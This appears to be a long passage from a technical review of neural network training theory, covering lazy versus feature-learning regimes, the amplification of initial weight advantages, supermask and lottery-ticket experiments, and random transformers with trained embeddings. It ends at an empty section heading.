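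Chizat and colleagues had already run a similar comparison on CIFAR-10. A widened VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training, but only 61.7% when they trained its linear approximation. The linearized network also got only 61.0% of its training images right, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary one, so some of the gap may come from incomplete optimization, which Kosoy's exact solution would rule out. Still, the gap is very large for an approximation meant to describe ordinary training.

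A smaller experiment by Chizat and colleagues shows what the approximation loses. They generated data from a network with three hidden units and trained a larger ReLU network on it. When the larger network started with small weights, its units turned toward the three directions used by the original. With large starting weights, it still fitted the training data, but its units barely moved and it did not learn those directions. In a version with 100 inputs, accuracy on new data was worse with larger starting weights, eventually falling to that of the linearized model.

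Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured when the linear approximation starts to work. They trained ResNet20, an image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for some number of epochs (full passes through the training images), then replaced it with its linear approximation around its current weights and finished training that approximation. Switching after three or four epochs cut the error to a third or less of that from linearizing at the starting weights. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs essentially matched 200 epochs of ordinary training.

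The kernel also changed rapidly for two or three epochs, then more slowly at a steady rate. The tangent space at initialization therefore contained only poor candidates, and training had to move the network to a tangent space that contained good ones. After that, Wentworth's picture of selection within a tangent space fits fairly well.

Fort and colleagues also copied a network partway through training and gave the two copies different random batches. Copies separated very early ended up in different low-loss regions of weight space, with a barrier of higher error on the straight line between them, while copies separated after the first few epochs ended up in the same region. The starting weights therefore did not fully determine even the region where training ended. Lowering the learning rate did not make the linear approximation accurate either, because ordinary training at extremely low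 rates still outperformed linearized training during those first epochs.

### When networks leave the linear regime

*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) found that, with 10,000 training examples, fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks tended to do better when their features changed. Mingard and colleagues' main experiment used a wide, fully connected network and 10,000 images of digits, so it was probably a favorable case for theories in which features stay fixed.

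More recent work treats laziness as largely under engineers' control. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes how the same finite network can train in either regime, depending on how its output is scaled, and notes that transformers, the networks behind language models, reach qualitatively different solutions in the two limits. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) proves that adding random noise to the training labels pushes every hidden unit of a wide two-layer linear network out of the lazy regime by gradually shrinking the first layer's weights. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) relates grokking, a delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing, to a delayed move from lazy training to feature learning.

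Individual layers can be lazy too. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) compares three ways of scaling networks as they get deeper. Only the one that keeps every layer out of the lazy regime gave consistently lower loss on held-out data as depth increased. This gives developers who scale up networks a practical reason to avoid the conditions under which Wentworth's approximation holds.

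There is some dispute about whether lazy networks lack feature learning. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proposes a definition under which features evolve in the lazy regime, because they capture correlations between data points that change during training. The definition broadens what counts as a feature but doesn't enlarge the set of functions in the initial tangent space.

The approximation is therefore reliable for very wide networks with the right scaling and small learning rates, and it can work well for fully connected networks on simple tasks. For ResNet20, it became accurate only after the first epochs. Lavie and colleagues say that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit, and that their kernel adapts to the task. In those networks, training changes the set of candidate functions and also picks one of them.

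## The view that training builds circuits from small initial advantages

On the constructive view, a random network has no working detectors for anything complex, but some of its units happen to respond very slightly more than others to what the task requires. Training amplifies these advantages until they become circuits.

### Why ready-made detectors are so rare

The view starts from Wentworth's argument that there are far too many possible functions for any network to have a ready-made unit for most of them. Counting only circuits, or only functions as special as a dog detector, still leaves at least exponentially many. (Theorems that find almost any small circuit inside a somewhat larger random network don't contradict this, because they rely on pruning.)

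Geometry makes the argument quantitative. Suppose a unit has d = 1,000 inputs and the feature it should detect is one direction among them. The unit's weights also form a direction, and the cosine similarity between the two is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when they are at right angles. For random weights:

- **A typical unit reaches about 0.03.** The squared cosines with 1,000 perpendicular directions add up to 1, so each averages 1/1,000, and the typical cosine is 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032.
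- **The best of 10,000 units reaches about 0.12.** The cosines nearly follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.032. The largest of 10,000 draws from a bell curve is typically 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, and 3.85 × 0.032 ≈ 0.12.
- **The chance that a given unit reaches 0.9 is below 10^−350.** The probability density of a cosine t is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2). The chance of exceeding 0.9 is therefore less than (1 − 0.9²)^((d−1)/2) = 0.19^499.5, or about 10^−360.

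Reaching a cosine of even 0.2 would take roughly ten billion units. At 0.12, if the inputs vary equally in all directions, the feature accounts for only 0.12², or about 1.5%, of the variance in the unit's weighted sum. That hardly makes the unit a detector, but it gives the unit a small lead over other units. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses similar reasoning to prove that, with enough units, every feature has a unit that is partly aligned with it and only slightly aligned with the other features.

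Wentworth's exception for edge detectors makes sense because they need few inputs. A filter that covers a 3 × 3 patch of gray pixels has nine weights, and a random filter of that size has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching a given pattern with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Ten thousand random filters would therefore include about two good matches for any particular edge.

### How training amplifies a small lead

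In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved how gradient descent acts on these small initial advantages in a simplified setting. Each input combines a few of d features, which are at right angles to one another, with noise that can be larger than the signal. The network has one hidden layer with slightly more units than there are features, and its random weights start tiny.

Most units have a squared overlap of at most 2σ₀² log d with every feature, where σ₀ is the spread of the initial weights. A small fraction, which Allen-Zhu and Li call lucky, exceed 2.02σ₀² log d for exactly one feature and stay below 2.01σ₀² log d for all the others. Their theorem applies to very large d, but the formula illustrates how small the initial advantage can be. With 1,000 features, all three thresholds correspond to a cosine of about 0.118, and a lucky unit's best overlap may be only a quarter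 of a percent larger than its second best.

A small initial advantage is enough because training increases it. A unit fires only when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold, and training changes its weights only on inputs that make it fire. A unit that slightly favors one feature at initialization fires a little more often when that feature is present, so its updates add more of that feature than of any other, which makes it fire for the feature more often still. The proof shows that a lucky unit's overlap with its feature grows faster than its other overlaps until it dominates, and then stays dominant for the rest of training. With enough units, every feature has at least one lucky unit.

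During this phase the network's accuracy stays around 50%, no better than chance, but the pattern of which inputs activate which units ends up bearing little relation to the initial one. The weights change just as much. A unit that starts at a cosine of 0.12 to a feature and ends up pointing straight at it has a cosine of only 0.12 with its own starting weights. Allen-Zhu and Li found similarly low cosines, about 0.2 or less, for most units in image networks trained on CIFAR-10. They stress that this process differs fundamentally from the one in neural tangent kernel theory, where features stay close to where they started.

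In this setting, training also gives every unit a faint mixture of all the other features, which depends on the data and gradient descent, not on initialization. The mixture barely affects ordinary inputs but makes the network vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes to them. Since independently trained networks acquire the same mixture, an attack designed for one also works on another.

In their proof, Allen-Zhu and Li raise the firing threshold by hand early in training and keep the output weights fixed. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) found similar dynamics without those steps in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, where they trained both layers together on a target made of perpendicular directions. A unit makes almost no progress toward its direction for a long time and then converges quickly, at a time proportional to 1/(a·c^(2I−2)). Here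 a is the direction's strength in the target, c is the unit's initial cosine with it, and I is a whole number, at least 2, that depends on the activation function. With I = 2, a unit with an initial cosine of 0.12 converges about 14 times sooner than one that starts at 0.032.

The network in that setting needs only on the order of P log P units to learn P directions. That is several hundred units for 100 directions, ignoring constant factors. By comparison, a network would need about 10^360 units to contain a ready-made match for just one direction in 1,000 dimensions. Amplification therefore removes the problem raised by the counting argument.

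Most units never become useful. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is because all units respond to the same error. The best-aligned units get the largest updates and soon reduce the error, which leaves a weaker signal for the others. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights, then keeps those other units small. With this mechanism added, their theory matched the learning curves of trained networks. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) reports the same split in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Lucky units grew toward the relevant feature, while unlucky ones hardly changed.

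### The strong and moderate forms

People who think training builds circuits can disagree about how much initialization matters. In the strong form of the view, the data determine which features the network learns, and initialization only affects which of several equivalent units learns each one. In the moderate form, the data allow several solutions, and small initial advantages determine which one training builds.

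Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, proved a simple case of the strong form. Their network is trained to compute a weighted sum of its inputs. Two ReLU units can do this if one points along the direction of the target's weights and the other points the opposite way. With four or more units, infinitely many other arrangements also fit perfectly. But if the weights start small enough, SGD turns every unit toward one of those two directions. The sign of a unit's initial output weight determines which one. The pull toward that direction is equally strong wherever the unit points, so even a unit that starts facing somewhat the wrong way turns around.

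Initialization then affects only how much each unit contributes to the learned function. Among units that end up pointing the same way, each one's share is roughly proportional to G², where G = (|a| + c)/2. Here |a| is the size of the unit's initial output weight and c is the component of its initial input weights along its final direction. If two units both have |a| = 1 but c is 0.2 for one and −0.4 for the other, then G is 0.6 and 0.3, and the first unit contributes about four times as much. Anyone who knows the target can calculate these shares before training, but they don't change the function the network learns.

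*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives an example of the moderate form, using images in which either of two features is enough to identify the class, as wheels or headlights might be for a car. Initial overlaps determine which feature a network learns for each class. Once the network fits the training labels using that feature, little error remains to make it learn the other, so it misclassifies about half of the images that show only one of the two. Averaging the outputs of several independently trained networks removes nearly all of these errors.

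Results from real networks fit this account. Ten ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with different random seeds (the numbers that fix all the random choices in a training run) had a mean test accuracy of 71.66% and differed by only about 0.4 points. Averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 76.85%, so the networks must have made different mistakes, as one would expect if they had learned different features.

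### Forecasts from the starting weights

The two forms make different predictions. If the strong form is right, measuring features at initialization may show which unit will do a given job, but not what the network will learn. A new seed should move the same features to different units, while new data should change the features themselves. If the moderate form is right, the same measurements could show which solution will develop, and a new seed could change the network's behavior as much as new data.

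*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) varied both data and seed. The researchers trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The rules give different answers for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", and only the main-clause rule produces correct English. They also trained the networks to copy sentences, and varied whether these had a clause in the middle, as the unicorn sentence does.

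Without such sentences, none of the 50 seeds led to the main-clause rule. When all the copied sentences were of this kind, the networks strongly favored it. With a mixture, some runs never settled, and those that did scored either about 100% or about 0% on sentences that distinguish the rules. Every run scored perfectly on ordinary test sentences, so those could not show which rule a network had learned. The data determined which rules were likely, and the seed mattered when the data left both rules possible.

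Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar range where chance matters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with random weights and then continued training, repeating this 80 times for each data mixture. When 5% of the data came from a multiple-choice exam, most runs failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, one with accuracy near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. When the exam made up more than 20% of the data, all runs roughly matched or beat guessing. A model three times as large did so consistently at 10%.

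However, differences between seeds may come from the order of the training examples rather than from initialization, because the seed usually sets both. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) started every run of a given model from identical pretrained weights and varied only the batches. For two of the models, most runs generalized well to new kinds of images, but one or two did much worse.

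It also looks difficult to predict which parts of a model will carry a circuit. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracked the attention heads (components that move information between words) that language models use to make verbs agree with their subjects. In Pythia-1b, two heads did nearly all of this early on, but by step 18,000 a different head had become the most important. None of the models examined had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at step 143,000. If the most important heads change this much after the circuit has formed, the random initial weights are unlikely to show which heads will matter most in the end. The theorem that units with an initial advantage keep it evidently doesn't apply to these models.

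Measuring each circuit's own parts at initialization may not be enough to predict which circuit a model will learn, either. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studied a simplified transformer with three possible circuits for copying text. It found that initialization determined which one the model learned, but that two of the three benefited from large starting weights in parts they did not use.

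*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers some evidence for the strong form. In a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions, the ranking of attention heads by importance was stable across five seeds, which the paper attributes to the data and the training objective. The data and objective could explain why heads in one layer matter more than heads in another, but they can't favor a particular head within a layer, because those heads start out interchangeable.

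The starting weights matter when someone sets them deliberately. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, networks that learn to imitate one layer of a language model using features that are rarely active. Of the features that started in random directions, 11% ended up close to one of the original layer's neurons, compared with 92% of those that started in the neurons' own directions. This fits the moderate form only loosely, because the researchers gave the features a very large initial advantage and some features barely moved in training.

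### Whether amplification is a kind of selection

Someone who favors selection can reply that amplifying an advantage is itself selection. Training starts with 10,000 units, amplifies the one with the largest initial advantage and leaves most of the others small. This is close to Vaniver's point that gradients weigh good subcircuits against bad ones, and it seems right as a description of which unit comes to perform the computation.

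A unit's initial advantage explains very little of the finished detector. Picking one unit out of 10,000 takes about 13 yes-or-no choices, since 2^13 is roughly 8,000. Picking out a direction in 1,000 dimensions to within a cosine of 0.9 takes about 1,200, since 2^1,200 is roughly 10^361. Choosing the luckiest unit therefore accounts for about 1% of the choices, and the training data supply the rest through many small updates. Calling each update a selection among nearby settings of the weights would not rule out construction, since biological evolution, Wentworth's example of construction, also works by selection in every generation.

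An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li on averaging networks distinguishes more sharply between selecting existing features and building new ones. If training only selected among features present at the start, ten networks trained together as one large network should do at least as well as ten trained separately and averaged, because the large network could choose from all the same features. This held for models with fixed random features. In one such model on CIFAR-10, joint training reached 74.71% accuracy and averaging reached 73.29%. It did not hold for ordinary ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-100, where joint training reached 68.88%, below both a single network and the 76.85% from averaging. The features that made averaging useful must have developed during separate training.

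The remaining dispute is largely about how many solutions the data allow, which can vary even for a single task. Qin and colleagues' networks all failed to learn the main-clause rule when nothing in the data favored it, as the strong form predicts. When the data were mixed, networks with different seeds learned different rules, as the moderate form predicts.

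## What networks with frozen random weights can do

Ordinary training can change every weight, so it is hard to tell afterward how much of a circuit came from the random initialization. Researchers can separate the contributions of initialization and training by freezing the random weights and training something else, such as a mask or how the network encodes its inputs. But the trained part can also hold a lot of information, so the meaning of each result depends on what the researchers optimized and how many parameters they trained.

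### Masks that work without weight training

The first such result was a by-product of research on winning tickets. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) pruned a trained LeNet and reset the remaining weights to their initial values, much as Frankle and Carbin had done, but then tested the network without retraining. It classified nearly 40% of the MNIST digits correctly, compared with the roughly 10% an untrained network gets by chance. They coined the term "supermask" for a mask that makes a network of untrained random weights perform well above chance.

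They then found a better rule, which keeps weights that are large after training and have the same sign they started with. Accuracy was about 80% on MNIST and 24% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. When they also replaced each surviving weight with a constant of the same sign, accuracy rose to 86% and 41%. Nobody optimized these masks directly, but the rule uses the final values of all 266,000 weights in LeNet, so each mask contains 266,000 yes-or-no decisions from a full training run.

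Next, Zhou and colleagues trained the masks themselves. Each weight gets an adjustable number that sets the probability of keeping it. Every training step draws a random mask from these probabilities, and SGD adjusts the numbers while the weights stay frozen. Scaling up the surviving weights in each layer to make up for the deleted ones also helped. The table shows the best test accuracy of each approach.

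| What produced the network | MNIST, LeNet | CIFAR-10, Conv-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask from the rule, random weights | 79.3% | 24.0% |
| Mask from the rule, signed constants | 86.3% | 41.0% |
| Learned mask, random weights | 95.3% | 65.3% |
| Learned mask, random weights scaled up | 97.8% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary training of the weights | 97.7% | 78.3% |

Learned masks therefore perform almost as well as ordinary training, but they also have as many trainable parameters, one per weight (266,000 for LeNet and about two million for Conv-6).

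### Why masking is a form of training

Zhou and colleagues explained their results by arguing that masking is a kind of training. If a weight starts at 0.05 and training shrinks it to 0.01, pruning sets it to zero, moving it further in the same direction. If training instead raises the weight to 0.4, the mask keeps it and the reset returns it to 0.05. The masked network reproduces many of the changes that training made toward zero and discards the others.

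They tested this on networks they retrained after pruning. Freezing the pruned weights at their initial values generally worked much worse than freezing them at zero. But zeroing only the pruned weights that had moved toward zero, and leaving the others at their initial values, matched the standard method of zeroing them all at low levels of pruning and beat it at high levels. Zeroing the same number of pruned weights at random did significantly worse, and zeroing the ones that had moved away from zero did worst.

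The same experiments help explain why a ticket's starting values let it train well. Tickets with newly drawn weights trained about as well as the originals if each weight kept its original sign. Giving every weight in a layer the same magnitude also worked, as long as the signs were kept. If only the sign matters, the random draw contributes about one bit per weight, no more than the mask does.

### Edge-popup

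In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) suspected that drawing a new random mask at every step made the search unstable. Their method, edge-popup, instead gives each weight a score and always keeps the weights with the highest scores.

1. Draw random weights, freeze them, and give each one a positive random score.
2. In each layer, keep the k% of weights with the highest scores and treat the others as zero.
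3. Run a batch of training images through this subnetwork and measure the loss L.
4. Update every score, including those of the deleted weights. For the weight w that connects unit u to unit v, the rule is s ← s − α · w · Z · ∂L/∂I, where Z is the output of u, I is the total input to v, and α is the step size.
5. Return to step 2. A deleted weight whose score has risen far enough comes back and pushes out another.

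The product w · Z is what the connection adds, or would add, to the input of unit v. If adding it would lower the loss, the score rises. The gradient of the loss with respect to a score is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in a score usually doesn't change which weights are in the top k%. Edge-popup therefore calculates the update as though each mask entry were equal to its score. Ramanujan and colleagues proved that when one connection replaces another in this way, the loss on the current batch falls, provided the loss is smooth and the swap changes the unit's input only slightly.

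The update is also closely related to ordinary training, where the gradient for the weight would be Z · ∂L/∂I. Each score therefore changes in proportion to the weight multiplied by the change SGD would make to it. The score rises when SGD would move the weight away from zero and falls when SGD would move it toward zero. Edge-popup therefore tends to keep the weights that training would enlarge, which is broadly consistent with Zhou and colleagues' account.

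The best-known result is on ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 categories. Ramanujan and colleagues took a random Wide ResNet-50, which has 69 million weights, and kept 30% of them. The resulting subnetwork of 20.6 million weights reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million. This is a strong lottery ticket, meaning a subnetwork of random weights that performs competitively with no weight training at all. (Theorists have since proved that such subnetworks exist in any random network that is large enough.)

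Edge-popup reached 73.3% by adjusting 69 million scores, more than three times the number of weights in ResNet-34. Specifying which 30% of 69 million weights to keep takes about 61 million bits. The same Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1% when its weights are trained. The 73.3% also depended on giving all the random weights in a layer the same size and a random sign. With weights drawn from a normal distribution, the best subnetwork reached 67.95%.

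Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was highest when edge-popup kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible subnetworks is largest at 50%. When edge-popup keeps nearly all the weights, it has few subnetworks to choose from and the output is close to random, so the intact network is not already a working classifier. Widening the original network improved accuracy even when the subnetwork stayed the same size, and a wide enough Conv-6 contained a subnetwork that matched the fully trained network. These results fit the combinatorial argument for sense (b), in which a good subnetwork exists at initialization but works only once a mask removes the other weights.

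*Slot Machines* (2021) gives each connection K fixed random values and selects one of them, instead of deciding whether to delete the connection. LeNet reached 97.0% on MNIST with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight. A six-layer convolutional network with eight values per connection did better on CIFAR-10 than the same network with trained weights. Selecting a value takes one yes-or-no choice for each of LeNet's 266,000 connections when K = 2, and three when K = 8. As K grows, the available values fill in the whole range and picking one becomes almost the same as setting the weight freely, so it would be odd to say that the trained network was latent in that many random values.

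### Newer ways to find the masks

A good subnetwork may exist without any known method being able to find it. *Plant 'n' Seek* (2021) tested this by hiding known tickets in random networks. Edge-popup could recover a strong ticket that made up about half of the weights, but it missed much sparser ones. Edge-popup's results also depend heavily on how many weights it keeps in each layer, which the user must choose in advance. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a three-layer network with only 950 weights allows over 18 million combinations of these choices. Across the range of settings it tried on Fashion-MNIST, edge-popup's accuracy varied from 18.6% to 84.4%.

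Their solution is to add dummy scores that aren't attached to any weight. The method ranks the real and dummy scores in a layer together and keeps a weight only if its score ranks high enough, so the search determines what share of each layer's weights survives. The main test network had three hidden layers of 256 units, or about 334,000 weights, and learned from 5,000 images. The dummy scores doubled the number of scores to adjust, but freezing them at their random starting values lowered accuracy only from 80.3% to 79.9%.

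With 90% of the weights deleted, double-scoring reached 78.0% accuracy and edge-popup 77.7%. With about half deleted, both reached about 84%, close to the 84.5% of the full network after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, with the same number of weights kept, the two methods were about equal, at 46.7% and 46.2%. Double-scoring therefore doesn't seem to find better subnetworks than edge-popup at a given size, but it removes most of the trial and error in choosing the size. In one experiment with 81% of the weights deleted, training the remaining weights raised accuracy only from 82.5% to 83.4%.

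Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, replace the scores with gates that can be partly open. Each frozen weight is multiplied by z = max(0, min(1, μ + ε)), where μ is a learned number and ε is fresh random noise. The training objective penalizes the expected number of open gates. Because z varies smoothly between 0 and 1, the method can use ordinary gradients. After training, it keeps the weights with μ above zero. Like edge-popup, it learns one number per weight.

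A random Wide ResNet-50 reached 88% on CIFAR-10 with 90.5% of its weights deleted. Tsayag and Lindenbaum compare this with edge-popup, which reached the same accuracy with 50% deleted, though that doesn't show how edge-popup would do with 90% deleted. They also applied the gates to transformers that classify images. Swin-T reached 80% with half of its weights deleted, compared with 87.3% after full training, and ViT-base reached 76% with 90% deleted. LeNet reached only 96% on MNIST, below the best supermasks from 2019, so the gains are not uniform.

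### Do supermasks match winning tickets?

Daniel Filan proposed testing the lottery ticket conjecture by checking whether rewound winning tickets are the same subnetworks that a direct search for masks finds. Supermasks make this test possible. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* argues that if the two were nearly identical, that would be very strong evidence for the conjecture.

Nobody seems to have compared the masks weight by weight in a random network, but Christopherson and colleagues came close by comparing the masks' accuracy. They ran iterative magnitude pruning and applied its masks to the untrained weights. On Fashion-MNIST, these masks gave 74.3% accuracy with half of the weights left, compared with 84.0% for edge-popup on the same random weights. With a tenth left, the accuracies were 64.2% and 77.7%. On CIFAR-10, the pruning masks gave 41.7% and edge-popup 46.2% with about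 16% of the weights left, and 23.4% and 42.8% with about 9% left.

Masks from magnitude pruning are therefore supermasks too, and fairly good ones. In these experiments, a rewound ticket was much better before training than Filan and Kokotajlo had assumed. But the gaps in accuracy mean that the two methods found different subnetworks. The half-size networks from magnitude pruning matched the full network once trained, so they were winning tickets in the usual sense, but their masks were not the best ones for the untrained weights. In *Plant 'n' Seek*, magnitude pruning likewise recovered planted tickets that still needed training but none of the planted strong tickets.

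The masks could still overlap substantially. *Lottery Jackpots Exist in Pre-trained Models* (2021) found that a learned mask and a magnitude mask for ResNet-50 agreed by more than 95% when each removed about 90% of the weights. But that network was already trained, so many weights it didn't need were close to zero, and both methods would tend to delete them. Chance agreement may also be high, since two unrelated masks of this size would agree on 82% of the weights if the measure counts shared deletions.

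Filan's test also needs a baseline, because magnitude pruning doesn't always find the same ticket. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) repeated the pruning from the same initial weights, with some of the other sources of randomness held fixed. The masks overlapped more than they would by chance, but generally by less than 60% on Fashion-MNIST. A supermask that overlapped a winning ticket by 50% might therefore be as similar to it as another winning ticket is.

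Even a large overlap would be weaker evidence than Filan suggested. Edge-popup raises a weight's score when SGD would enlarge that weight, and magnitude pruning keeps the weights that SGD has made large. So the two methods should select many of the same weights even if training the full network doesn't rely on any particular subnetwork. The evidence so far counts against the strong version of the conjecture, that both methods find the same subnetwork, but doesn't establish how much their subnetworks overlap.

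### Random transformers with trained embeddings

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, adjusted far fewer numbers than the mask searches did. They trained only a transformer's two input tables and its output table, and froze everything in between at its random values. The embedding table turns each token in the input sequence, such as a word or digit, into a list of numbers, and a second table adds a list that marks the token's position. The output table (the unembedding) turns the final activations into a prediction.

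Their main models had two layers, each 1,024 units wide, with about 25 million frozen weights. The four tasks were as follows:

- adding two numbers modulo 199, as on a clock with 199 hours
- reading up to 30 pairs of markers and values, then giving the value for one marker (the "needle in a haystack")
- adding two ten-digit numbers
- deciding whether a sequence of up to 60 parentheses is balanced

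Random transformers solved all four tasks, with a median accuracy of 100% over ten runs. The table gives the number of trained values and the accuracy when Zhong and Andreas trained fewer of the tables.

| Task | Numbers trained | All three tables | Output table only | Both input tables only | Token and output tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 204,000 | 100% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% |
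| Needle in a haystack | 627,000 | 100% | 17.7% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Ten-digit addition | 104,000 | 100% | 27.3% | 100% | 48.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 90,000 | 100% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

The trained tables make up between 0.4% and 2.4% of each model. (The count for modular addition, which Zhong and Andreas list, fits a clock with 97 hours. With 199 hours it would be about 413,000, which is still under 2%.)

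Training only the output table directly tests whether the computation was present in sense (a), because the table can use any direction in the last layer. On modular addition, the network memorized nearly half of the training sums, but its accuracy on new sums was 0.4%, about what guessing among 199 answers would give. So with random embeddings, no direction in the last layer came close to computing modular addition. On parentheses, a simplified transformer that adds up its inputs instead of using attention reached 97.3%, so much of that task is just counting, which makes the 92.3% less striking.

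The random interior becomes useful when the input encoding is trained as well. Zhong and Andreas conclude that this interior already performs the task on some subset of possible inputs, and that training only has to find the right encoding. But for modular addition, the trained embeddings arrange the numbers in circles, as fully trained networks do, and that arrangement is a large part of the solution. The random layers contribute a way of combining points on the circles that training created. Training all three tables on the needle task also produced attention patterns like those of induction heads, a copying circuit in trained language models.

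The computation is also spread across many units rather than confined to a small subnetwork. In the random transformer for modular addition, ten directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the embeddings, while the ten most variable individual units accounted for only 2.8%. The trained tables steer the activations into a small subspace where the random layers happen to do something useful. This resembles sense (b), with a learned encoding in place of a mask. A mask that deleted most of the units would probably destroy the computation.

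The architecture seems to matter as well. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one token at a time, got only 53.0% on ten-digit addition at the same width, even though all its weights were trained.

### Where random interiors fall short

Transformers with frozen random interiors need to be much wider than fully trained ones. With 16 units per layer, a fully trained transformer reached 97.2% accuracy on modular addition, while one with a random interior reached 1.3%. A wide random layer has many directions, some of which may happen to combine inputs in the right way, but a narrow layer has to be trained to do this.

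Zhong and Andreas measured how complex a computation a transformer with frozen random inner layers can support by having it imitate a smaller random transformer. The error was low when the smaller transformer had up to about 12 units per layer, but rose sharply at 16 and again at 32, even when the imitator had hundreds of units. Their four algorithmic tasks can be solved in a small, fixed number of dimensions, which is probably why models with frozen layers do so well on them.

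Memorization was much harder for transformers with frozen random interiors. The task was to learn 262,144 arbitrary associations, each linking a pair of numbers to a third. A fully trained transformer with 128 units per layer learned 80.5% of them, compared with 4.5% for one with a random interior. The random transformer had fewer trainable parameters, about 263,000 rather than 660,000, but it also stored less in each, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88.

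On simple children's stories, a random transformer with 512 units per layer and about 10 million trained parameters reached a loss of 2.64. A fully trained network with 32 units per layer and 0.7 million parameters did about equally well, and the best fully trained models reached 1.35. The random transformer's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed roughly on topic, but made little sense. Going from two frozen layers to four raised the loss slightly, although extra layers should help if they contain useful latent circuits for language.

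Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training develops the mechanisms they found or builds different ones. Their results show that random layers can take part in an algorithm, which makes it easier for training to build one. They don't show that a trained network's circuits developed from computations the random layers already performed.

### Readable features in random networks

A related risk is mistaking a feature that people can describe for a circuit that training built. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Another language model then describes each feature, and the feature scores high if the description predicts which words activate it.

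Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this method to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, comparing the trained models with versions whose weights were random. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The trained versions had a clearer lead in the smallest models.

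The language model's weights stayed fixed, but the autoencoders were trained, and each had 64 times as many features as the layer had units. For the largest Pythia model, whose layers have 4,096 units, that is roughly two billion trained weights per autoencoder. Even with that much freedom, the scores fell to near chance in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. The autoencoders were evidently picking up a real regularity, though it could be as simple as a random network responding similarly to the same word each time.

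Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, which is expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens and became no more complex with depth. A feature for the word "dog" in a random network may therefore be easy to describe and score well, but it mostly reflects the input, and the network has not computed anything about dogs. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same analysis on a randomized network before concluding that a feature was learned.

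## Why a large random network contains almost any small one

Methods such as edge-popup find good subnetworks in particular random networks. A series of theorems, the first from 2020, explains why such subnetworks exist. For any given small network, a large enough random network almost certainly has a mask that turns it into a close copy of the small one. Christopherson and colleagues consider the existence of strong lottery tickets settled and see finding them as the remaining difficulty.

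### The first proof

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved the first of these theorems in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). The small network to copy, called the target, has l layers of d units each. The random network has 2l layers, and its width is polynomial in quantities such as d, l and 1/ε, where ε is the largest difference allowed between the outputs of the copy and the target. With high probability, some mask leaves a subnetwork whose output is within ε of the target's on every input of length at most 1.

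The proof copies the target one weight at a time. For a connection with weight w, it keeps hidden units that already multiply their input by almost exactly w and deletes the rest. A random unit rarely comes that close, so the proof needs a great many of them. *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata, 2020) gives the number as about d² × (64l²d³/ε²) × log(2d²l/δ) units per added layer, for a target with l layers of d units, an error of ε and a chance of failure δ. With three layers of 100 units, an error of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, that comes to about 10^18 units per added layer. Ramanujan and colleagues had matched a trained ResNet-34 with a random network only about three times its size, so the theorem required a far larger network than practice seemed to need.

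### Adding up random weights

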